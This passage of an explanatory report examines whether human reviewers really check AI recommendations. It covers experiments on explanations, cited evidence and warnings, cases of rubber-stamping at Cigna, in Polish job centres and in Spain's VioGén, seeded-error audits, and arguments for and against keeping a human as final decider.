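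Radiologists also found it easier to reject a wrong diagnosis than to find the right one. According to Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning kept more than 90% of GPT-4's right diagnoses and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones. Because they still finished below its 80% accuracy, they can have corrected at most about 37% of the wrong diagnoses. The explanation apparently helped them little with the fourth link, substituting the right answer.

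### Evidence that a reviewer can check

An explanation of a car's estimated price shows how the AI weighed the mileage and the brand, but a participant can't use it to look up what the car is worth. If the AI provides a quotation from a document, however, the reviewer can open the page and compare.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built on this principle for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company that has bought a debt sues to collect it and the person sued doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had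 defects that should have prevented it.

For each requirement, the assistant extracts relevant quotations and tables, then discards any it can't find in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

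The largest improvement was on the requirement that the file contain sworn evidence of the "charge-off balance", the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on this requirement and took 30% less time. But the published rates imply that errors fell from 29 to 11 in 204 reviews, and that 17 of the 18 avoided errors were wrongful rejections of valid claims. Of 14 defective claims, students caught 12 with the assistant and 11 without it.

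The assistant helped defendants more on another requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it claimed in its original complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 violations with the assistant and 11 without it. Their overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed, because they also rejected more valid requests.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate with the assistant than it was alone, though the differences could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. The results fit that advice, since time savings were clearest where students would otherwise have searched many pages for a fact. Savings were smaller and not statistically significant for tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

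Making checks easier matters more as an AI improves. In the earlier example of a radiologist with a 99% accurate AI, each check took four minutes but saved her only 0.8 minutes on average. If a link to the evidence cut the check to 30 seconds without making it less effective, checking would save more time than it took. Of the changes tested here, making checks easier is the only one that made review both faster and more accurate.

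However, a reviewer who checks only the cited passages will miss whatever the AI overlooked. A highlighted sentence on page 12, for example, can confirm that the company stated a balance, but it can't rule out a contradiction on page 40.

### Warnings and traffic lights

The easiest change is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image had more dark or light cells. The AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

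| Experiment | What participants heard about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% |
| | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% |
| | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
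| | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments, but the effects were small. The type of message accounted for about 4% of the variation in error rates (partial η² of 0.043 and 0.039). In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while people had the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. This is easy to do, but the two wordings did not produce significantly different results in the first experiment.

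Participants without AI help got 96% of the difficult images right, so most people could see the correct answer. Participants who were warned but saw the AI's label above the image were still eight times as likely to get it wrong as those without AI help. In the first experiment, the warnings did not seem to make people reject more good advice, but a warning is too unreliable to count as an effective safeguard under Article 14 of the AI Act.

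Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians in the earlier trial of chatbot advice with planted errors had completed a 20-hour AI course, and the errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect without eliminating it.

A warning about a particular case directs the reviewer's attention to it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. All the physicians had AI training. *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a summary of the trial's registration, lists the minimum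 as ten hours.

The design combined two cues. The first was general, ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

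This is encouraging, because the light needs no second doctor and takes only a moment to read. But the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and it measured reasoning scores rather than how often physicians caught errors. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light will make a wrong answer look safer. Physicians may also have deferred to the light, which would improve their answers only when the light was right.

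A red light would be less reliable if the AI rarely made errors. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. When half of the advice is wrong, about 95% of red lights mark a real error. When the AI is 99% accurate, only about 15% do, and physicians might learn to ignore the light.

### How accurate the AI was

| Repair | Main result | Cost | AI accuracy in the test |
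|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first (heart-sound trial) | No benefit when the AI was always wrong | An extra answer per case | 90%, falling to 0% |
| Answer first (Everett and colleagues) | 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first | About a minute per case | 87% |
| Second person settles disagreements (Berger and colleagues) | 0.2 to 6.6 points better than AI advice, but fewer AI errors caught | A second person in 20–49% of cases | 52–87% |
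| Explanation by features (Matschak and colleagues) | No clear effect on harmful switches | Reading time | 50% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 12.2 points better than no AI | Reading time | 80% |
| Cited evidence (Worledge and colleagues) | 5.3 points better than no AI | None; 25.9% less time | 87–98%, depending on the requirement |
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | Seconds | 83% |
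| Accuracy figure and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | 7.6 points better than advice alone | Seconds, plus three more models | 50% |

Only the court assistant was more than 95% accurate, and only on two of its seven requirements. No case in the sample violated either of those two requirements, so all the assistant's errors on them were false alarms. None of these studies tested whether changing the review step helps people catch a defect that such an accurate AI has missed.

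Highly accurate AI makes few errors to study, which gives researchers a practical reason to use less accurate AI. Matschak's price model was 98% accurate until the team altered its input data to produce enough errors. If 100 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with a 99% accurate AI, about 82 of them would see no AI errors.

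## How to tell real review from rubber-stamping

An employer also has few errors to go on when it tries to tell whether its reviewers really check an accurate AI. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the AI's recommendation. When the AI is accurate, this rate does little to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, because even a careful reviewer seldom has reason to disagree.

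### Agreement with a 99% accurate AI

Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 cases with an AI that gets ten of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Catches most errors | 8 | 0 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Overrides the wrong cases | 0 | 8 | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The best reviewer and the one who never looks differ in only eight decisions. An auditor who drew 100 of the best reviewer's cases at random would have a 43% chance of finding no overrides. The best and worst reviewers have the same agreement rate. Colorado's rules count disagreement as evidence of human judgment, but an employer that asked for more of it might only turn the first reviewer into the third.

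The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because every caught error is an override:

catch rate ≤ share of recommendations overridden ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

An auditor needs to know a system's error rate to interpret how often reviewers override it. Reviewers who override 4% of recommendations catch at most a fifth of the errors if 20% of recommendations are wrong, but could catch them all if only 2% are wrong. Critics often cite records from an American insurer, Polish job centres and the Spanish police as proof of rubber-stamping, but none of these records comes with a usable error rate. All three systems also used simpler methods than today's AI.

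### Denials signed in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this review for some routine tests and procedures. Software called PxDx checked each procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

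Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, however good the software was. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the software only matches codes and is not AI, and that patients have already received treatment when the review happens, but neither point explains what the doctors checked.

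We can't tell from the record how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and he may be right about many of the mismatched codes. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. But successful appeals are a poor guide to the error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

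Two Cigna members have since sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim.

### Clerks who rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers and could accept or change the resulting profile. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that clerks changed just under 1% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, give a figure below 4%.

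There is good reason to suspect that clerks who accepted the system's profiles were rubber-stamping them. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Clerks had to justify a profile only if they changed it, and AlgorithmWatch reports that they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the change.

However, the count of overrides missed some of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that clerks sometimes chose which answers to enter to get the profile they wanted. These clerks exercised judgment, but the records would show them agreeing with the computer.

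It is also impossible to calculate what share of the errors the clerks caught, because the system had no measured standard for a correct classification. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70% in the middle and 15% in each of the others. The ministry estimated that this change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, which is probably more people than the clerks' overrides moved.

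Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which personal data the system would use. Clerks' deference to the system was not a ground for the ruling. Poland abolished profiling the following year.

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence. Officers answer a series of questions, and the program's score helps determine how much protection she gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying that police accept the score about 95% of the time.

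Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that audits algorithms, takes the same figure from a 2014 thesis. It adds that officers could raise a score but never lower it. An officer who thought a score too high therefore had to accept it, and the records would count that as agreement. Officers changed 5% of scores, all of them upwards. If fewer than 5% of scores were too low, officers could in principle have corrected every one, but if 20% were too low, they corrected at most a quarter of them.

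According to the Times investigation, about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported further harm. These figures are not the missing error rate, because a low score means only that further violence is less likely. Some of those scores may have been reasonable when the police made them.

The investigation also found that, of 98 murdered women whose cases a judicial review had examined, 55 had been scored as negligible or low risk. By Eticas's figures, between 87% and 94% of active cases had those scores from 2015 to 2021. If the scores had been uninformative, roughly 85 or more of the 98 victims would have had them. The scores therefore seem to have been informative, though they still missed more than half of these women. To judge the officers' review, an investigator would have to find out in how many of the 55 cases the police had evidence at the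 time that justified a higher score.

Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the scores even more when the pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no figures for the change. This may be more revealing than the 95% itself, because a drop in overrides suggests less checking if the program and the cases stayed much the same.

Spain has since revised the system, removing the "no risk" level and requiring more information about each woman, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced the new procedures on 30 June 2025. By the end of October, 85% of active cases (89,006 of 104,770) had a low-risk rating, according to the ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

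In March 2026, Madrid's regional government called for a review of the new procedures because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). That may be a good reason to investigate those cases, but it is weak evidence about the ratings overall, since about 89% of the region's active cases were rated low risk in October 2025.

### Planting known errors

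An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors among its reviewers' normal cases. Airports have done this with baggage screeners for more than two decades, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or clears the bag, the software displays a message saying whether she caught the artificial threat. It then logs the result and removes the picture so that she can examine the real bag.

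A hospital could test the review of AI reports in a similar way:

1. It chooses a scan for which stronger evidence, such as a biopsy, has since settled the right answer.
2. It attaches a wrong AI draft, preferably one that copies a mistake the software has made before.
3. It puts the case in the radiologist's normal queue, with the usual screen and workload.
4. It records whether she overrides the draft and whether her replacement is right.
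5. It stops the report before anyone can act on it, then tells her the result.

The hospital also has to check how she treats right drafts, because a radiologist who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### How many planted errors are enough

Seeding errors saves a great deal of time. With a 99% accurate AI, a hospital would need about 10,000 cases to collect 100 natural errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer in each case to find them. With a 99.9% accurate AI, it would need about 100,000 cases.

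If reviewers catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The usual formula for a catch rate d measured on n errors is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.098

Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. The formula also assumes the results are independent. If all 100 come from four radiologists, the hospital learns a fair amount about those four but much less about the rest of its staff.

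A perfect score needs a different calculation. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 seeded errors in a row, so a run of 60 without a miss is good evidence that her miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of errors tested gives roughly the same upper limit.

Small tests are a poor basis for judging individuals. A radiologist who catches five out of ten seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If a hospital ranked its staff on ten such errors each, the ranking would mostly be due to chance.

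### Where planted errors mislead

Seeding errors changes the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. If the AI is 99% accurate, adding 100 errors to 10,000 cases doubles the number of errors, and adding them to 1,000 cases raises it from 10 to 110. To increase the number by only a tenth, a hospital would have to spread its 100 seeded errors over 100,000 cases, which would lose much of the time seeding was meant to save. Several hospitals using the same product could pool their results instead.

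Reviewers may also check more carefully if they know some errors are planted. This is a benefit while the seeding continues, and it may be reason enough for a hospital to keep the program. But the measured catch rate may not hold in a department without seeding, or after the program ends.

Artificial errors can also be too easy to catch. The experts who scored teaching videos objected to the largest seeded errors about twice as often as to the smallest, so whoever designs the errors can largely determine the result. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes helps, but mistakes that nobody has noticed yet may be harder to see.

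The most important condition is that a planted error never reaches a real person. An artificial gun exists only on the screener's screen, but a false report could lead to surgery, and a false fraud alert could stop someone's benefits. Closed cases are safest, provided the software can't send the result to a patient's current record. With live cases, the organisation would need to hold every seeded decision until someone has restored the right recommendation. Where a delay could cause harm, as in emergency care, it should not seed live cases.

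### Overrides, time and second readings

Following up every override shows whether overrides help, but it can't reveal rubber-stamping. A reviewer who makes one override a year and gets it right has a perfect record, no matter how many of the AI's errors she missed.

Review time is more useful when compared with the difficulty of the case. A radiologist who is really checking the AI's output should usually take longer over a scan with six possible findings than over a clear one. If she spends the same 20 seconds on both, the hospital has reason to ask why. It could estimate difficulty from the length of the file, or from how long colleagues take without AI. A very short time can rule out a real check, as it did at Cigna, but a long one can't prove that the reviewer checked, since she may have left the file open while answering the phone.

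Employers can also use the same records to discourage checking. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. An article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a Cigna doctor named Day who handled claims outside PxDx. She read the medical records before denying care, so she cleared fewer cases than many of her peers.

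In a blind second review, another person checks for missed errors by judging a random sample of approved cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate and the first reviewer catches half of its errors without overturning any correct answers. About five in every 1,000 approved cases would still be wrong. A second reviewer who is right 98% of the time would find most of those five but would also disagree with about 20 correct answers, so a third person or later evidence has to settle the disputes.

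Second readings are expensive, but they help check whether the seeded errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. If the first reviewer correctly overrides five recommendations per 1,000 and the second readings imply that five errors remain, her catch rate on natural errors is about 50%. If she catches 80% of the seeded errors, they are probably too easy.

### What a deployer could record

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives organisations a template for documenting human oversight. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight to find patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce legal and contractual duties. For each layer, the organisation fills in what signals people monitor and how often, how they assess risk, what rules guide their decisions, and how they record their reasons. The template also has space for incident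 logs and escalation routes.

The template leaves the choice of measures to its users. A hospital could combine it with the audit measures above like this:

| Layer | Who might be responsible | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | The AI's draft, the final report, the reason for any override, the time spent and whether she opened the image |
| Systemic | Senior radiologist and clinical safety officer | Catch rate on seeded errors, accuracy of overrides, results of blind second readings and changes in the AI's performance |
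| Compliance | Compliance officer | Who may override or suspend the AI, incidents, and what the hospital did about each one |

System-level monitoring matters most for detecting rubber-stamping, because a radiologist can't see the errors she misses. It could also detect a failing AI sooner than she would. Most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that their AI had stopped working, but a safety officer with everyone's results could have seen its accuracy fall.

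Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses of AI, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. This result is useful for designing oversight, but it doesn't show whether anyone catches errors. The researchers acknowledge that it is still difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

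If an organisation presents human approval as a safeguard, it is fair to ask for evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Neely (2026), a business adviser, goes further in the short essay *A human in the loop is not a control*, arguing that any organisation without such evidence has no human in the loop. That stretches the term, since a person who must approve every decision is in the loop even if she catches nothing.

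Neely also proposes setting thresholds at which the AI must defer. Deciding in advance how to respond to a poor result makes sense, but returning every case to unaided reviewers could cause more errors than it prevents if the AI is more accurate than they are. A hospital whose radiologists catch only 20% of seeded errors might first give them fewer scans per hour, then repeat the test.

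## The case for and against keeping a human as final decider

If radiologists still miss most seeded errors after a hospital reduces their workload, the hospital has to ask whether radiologists should have the final say. Some experts would keep improving reviewers' jobs. Others would demand proof that review works, let the AI decide some cases alone, or keep a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy.

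### Giving reviewers what they need

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wants to keep human review but accepts much of the criticism of it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about review. One is that a system will pass unusual cases to a person, although many systems have no way to do this. Others are that the reviewer is free to reject the system's advice and that an explanation will help her find the system's mistakes.

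The last assumption is that reviewers intend to protect the people affected. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but managers set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Training these employees about automation bias would have done little, because their managers rewarded them for not checking.

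The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective review from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a similar list for hospitals, with time in place of intentions. The EDPS also asks employers to provide enough time, stable contracts, training that includes examples of the system failing, and outside audits. For critical decisions, it suggests two reviewers, who can work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Before blaming a reviewer for missing an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than she could handle.

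The case for keeping a human as final decider is that many reviewers who failed lacked a fair chance to succeed. Polish job-centre clerks had too little time, and some of their managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Their record is therefore poor evidence of what a well-trained clerk with enough time could do.

But people also fail in good conditions. Participants in the heart-sound trial had a quiet room and full freedom to overrule the AI, and many still abandoned correct answers. The EDPS itself quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then give the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is working.

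A defender of human review can reply that checking is sometimes much easier than doing the work. The law students who reviewed debt cases could click on a quotation to see whether it supported the AI's answer. This is a good reply for similar tasks, but it doesn't justify a general rule. The EDPS gives little evidence of how much its measures would help reviewers catch errors, and one study it cites is discouraging. In field experiments, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

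### Proof before use

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would require organisations to show how well people work with an algorithm before using it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He found none that required this kind of test before use.

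Green thinks these policies fail to help and also do harm, because the promise of review makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. By the override formula, almost any reviewer would improve on a system that is right in 4% of cases, but Green argues that the police should not have been using it.

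Green finds a deeper confusion in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and that if it can change some, the court needs to know whether it improves them.

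Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software became, and he puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
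|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Green therefore doesn't want a person to decide everything. He warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse where a trustworthy algorithm applies fixed rules.

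If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test them together, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires the city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

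The main objection is that this puts the burden of proof on only one side. Few agencies have tested their existing human decisions in this way, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. If an agency spends a year testing a better system, people are harmed in the meantime by mistakes the system would have prevented. The tests are also hardest to run on very accurate AI because it makes few errors for reviewers to catch.

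Green partly answers this by limiting the duty to high-stakes decisions and noting that experiments with the public are quick to run. He adds that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways. Another reply is that a faulty algorithm can affect everyone's cases, while one official's bad habits affect only her own. That justifies a higher standard of proof for the algorithm, but not an indefinite delay.

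Much of his evidence concerns risk scores far weaker than today's AI. Better systems make it less likely that an agency is using human review to excuse a bad product, but they add support to his doubt that people can check a system that outperforms them.

### Letting AI decide, then auditing it

Green's table leaves some decisions mainly to algorithms. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, applies a similar idea to medicine. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that doctors are poorly prepared for the large share of AI oversight that now falls to them. Some patients also have no suitable doctor. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that can do work normally done by an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool loses its value in a town without an ophthalmologist.

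In that town, the AI is worth using if it improves on the care patients get now, which may be none, even if a specialist would do better.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that hospitals give each doctor who stays in the loop a clear and limited role. In the long run, Price would have regulators test some AI products with minimal help from doctors, as independent tools for places with little medical expertise. Once a product is on the market, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples of its work.

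In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make the bolder prediction that AI alone will surpass both physicians and physicians with AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They reject the view that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they think such systems will be ready for some real medical work by 2030. The American Medical Association, however, insists that physicians must stay in the loop. Price's argument about access holds even if the association is right about patients who can easily see a good doctor.

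Audits find errors late. The EDPS points out that auditors examine sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn that the decision about them was wrong. With small samples, auditors are also slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose an AI normally makes errors in 1% of cases, and an auditor checks 200 random cases a month. If she raises the alarm at five or more errors, she will have a false alarm about one month in 20, but she will detect a doubling of the error rate in only 37% of months. With 1,000 cases a month and an alarm at 16 or more errors, she would detect the doubling in about 85% of months, with a similar rate of false alarms.

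The clinics that Price most wants to help are the least able to do this work. He describes software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A clinic would therefore need evidence from its own patients, and a clinic without an ophthalmologist has nobody to audit an eye test. An outside body could check samples from many clinics, but the arrangements for sharing results are poor. In a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price writes that medical AI errors often go unnoticed, and that when a health system does notice one, it has no obvious way to tell others.

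Price could fairly reply that reviewing every case also misses errors. It is better to compare the errors that reach patients under each arrangement, including the harm to those who go untreated because no reviewer is available. By that measure, audits look best where someone can reverse a wrong decision before it does much damage.

### A system that abstains

Selective automation tries to avoid the delay by choosing which cases the AI may handle before it gives an answer. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested this on ultrasound videos of the heart. Two AI models, EchoNet and PanEcho, estimated the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low value can indicate heart failure. The researchers built a separate model to predict when these estimates would be wrong:

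1. They took past videos for which clinicians had measured the ejection fraction, and calculated how far each AI estimate was from that measurement.
2. They ran each video through a neural network and recorded the activity of one of its internal layers, so that similar videos got similar sets of numbers.
3. For a new video, they predicted the AI's error from its errors on the most similar past videos.
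4. They set a limit on the predicted error. Below it, the AI gave an estimate. Above it, the AI abstained and left the measurement to a person.

A stricter limit makes the remaining estimates more accurate but gives people more work. The table shows the average error, in percentage points of ejection fraction, for the best of the four networks the researchers tried in step 2.

| Share of examinations the AI measures | EchoNet's error | PanEcho's error |
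|---|---|---|
| All, without selection | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

To bring EchoNet's average error down to 5 points, a hospital would have to let it measure only 43.4% of examinations and give the rest to people. That figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 26.2% to 88.6%). The table may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because some of the gain may come from choosing a better video. When an examination had several videos, the selective system used the one with the lowest predicted error, while the figures without selection are averages over all of them.

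PanEcho was the more accurate model, but selection helped it less. Leaving out the riskiest tenth of examinations did not reduce its average error. PanEcho is a foundation model, trained on varied data to produce 39 different measurements, and Kabra and colleagues suggest that the errors of such models are more scattered. Their method relies on similar videos producing similar errors, so it can miss an isolated failure. The strongest current AI is also trained very broadly, so the method may have the same problem there.

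When an AI abstains on the cases it is more likely to get wrong, people can reduce errors by deciding those cases more accurately than the AI would, even if they are less accurate than the AI is overall. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 10,000 cases and abstains on 1,000 of them, which contain 60 of its 100 errors. It makes 40 errors on the 9,000 cases it decides, and would have been right on 94% of the other 1,000. If people are right on 95% of those 1,000, they make 50 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 90. If they are right on only 90%, they make 100 errors, and the total rises to 140.

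Kabra and colleagues did not test whether they would. Both models did badly on poor-quality images, which are hard for people too, and on images taken with a contrast agent, a substance that makes the heart's chambers easier to see. A cardiologist may well do better on the contrast images. EchoNet was trained without them and tended to estimate an ejection fraction of 50% to 70% for them whatever the true value.

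A cardiologist who gets only the scans the AI rejects has no AI estimate to defer to, so automation bias should not affect her. She also sees more weak hearts, which should help her stay alert to them. But she loses the routine scans that teach doctors what a normal heart looks like, which increases the risk of deskilling. A hospital could reduce that risk by having her read a random sample of the easy scans without AI. Her readings would also help audit the cases the AI now decides alone.

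### Someone who answers for the decision

Some people would keep a human final decider even if the AI made fewer mistakes, because they want someone who can weigh values, hear an appeal and answer for the result.

The argument from values is clearest in public services. Suppose a woman applies for a benefit and describes a hardship she has no documents to prove. The law requires officials to prevent fraud and also to help people in need. An AI can estimate how likely her story is to be true, but the estimate doesn't settle how much risk of fraud the office should accept to help her. Green writes that public policies often have vague and conflicting goals, and that officials need discretion to respond to a person's circumstances. A decision like this may have no correct answer to check against, so a claim that the AI is 99% accurate has no clear meaning.

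A related argument concerns medicine. According to an article on AI regulation described by Bar-Ilan University, patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on a professional's judgment, so giving them notice and a right to complain treats them as more independent than they are. The article also presents care as a relationship as well as a supply of correct information. That leaves open whether the person who provides the care must also make the diagnosis.

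These reasons for keeping a human as final decider must be weighed against any loss of accuracy. If a reviewer lowers accuracy from 99% to 98%, ten more people in every 1,000 get a wrong decision, and they could reasonably ask how they benefited from having a human make it.

Keeping a human as final decider may not provide someone who can properly answer for the decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for events over which she had little control.

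Elish discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Days later, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver may have been careless, but she had not disabled the automatic braking or designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself.

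Official rules can create the same pattern. US regulations make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it, although software controls most of a modern flight. Elish writes that control has spread but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". An autopilot also meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Radiologists could end up in the same position if an AI product passes its safety assessment because they can reject its output.

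*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes how this would feel to a doctor. An endocrinologist thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is harmless, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and, if the AI is right, liability for the delay. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that she has reason to worry about liability.

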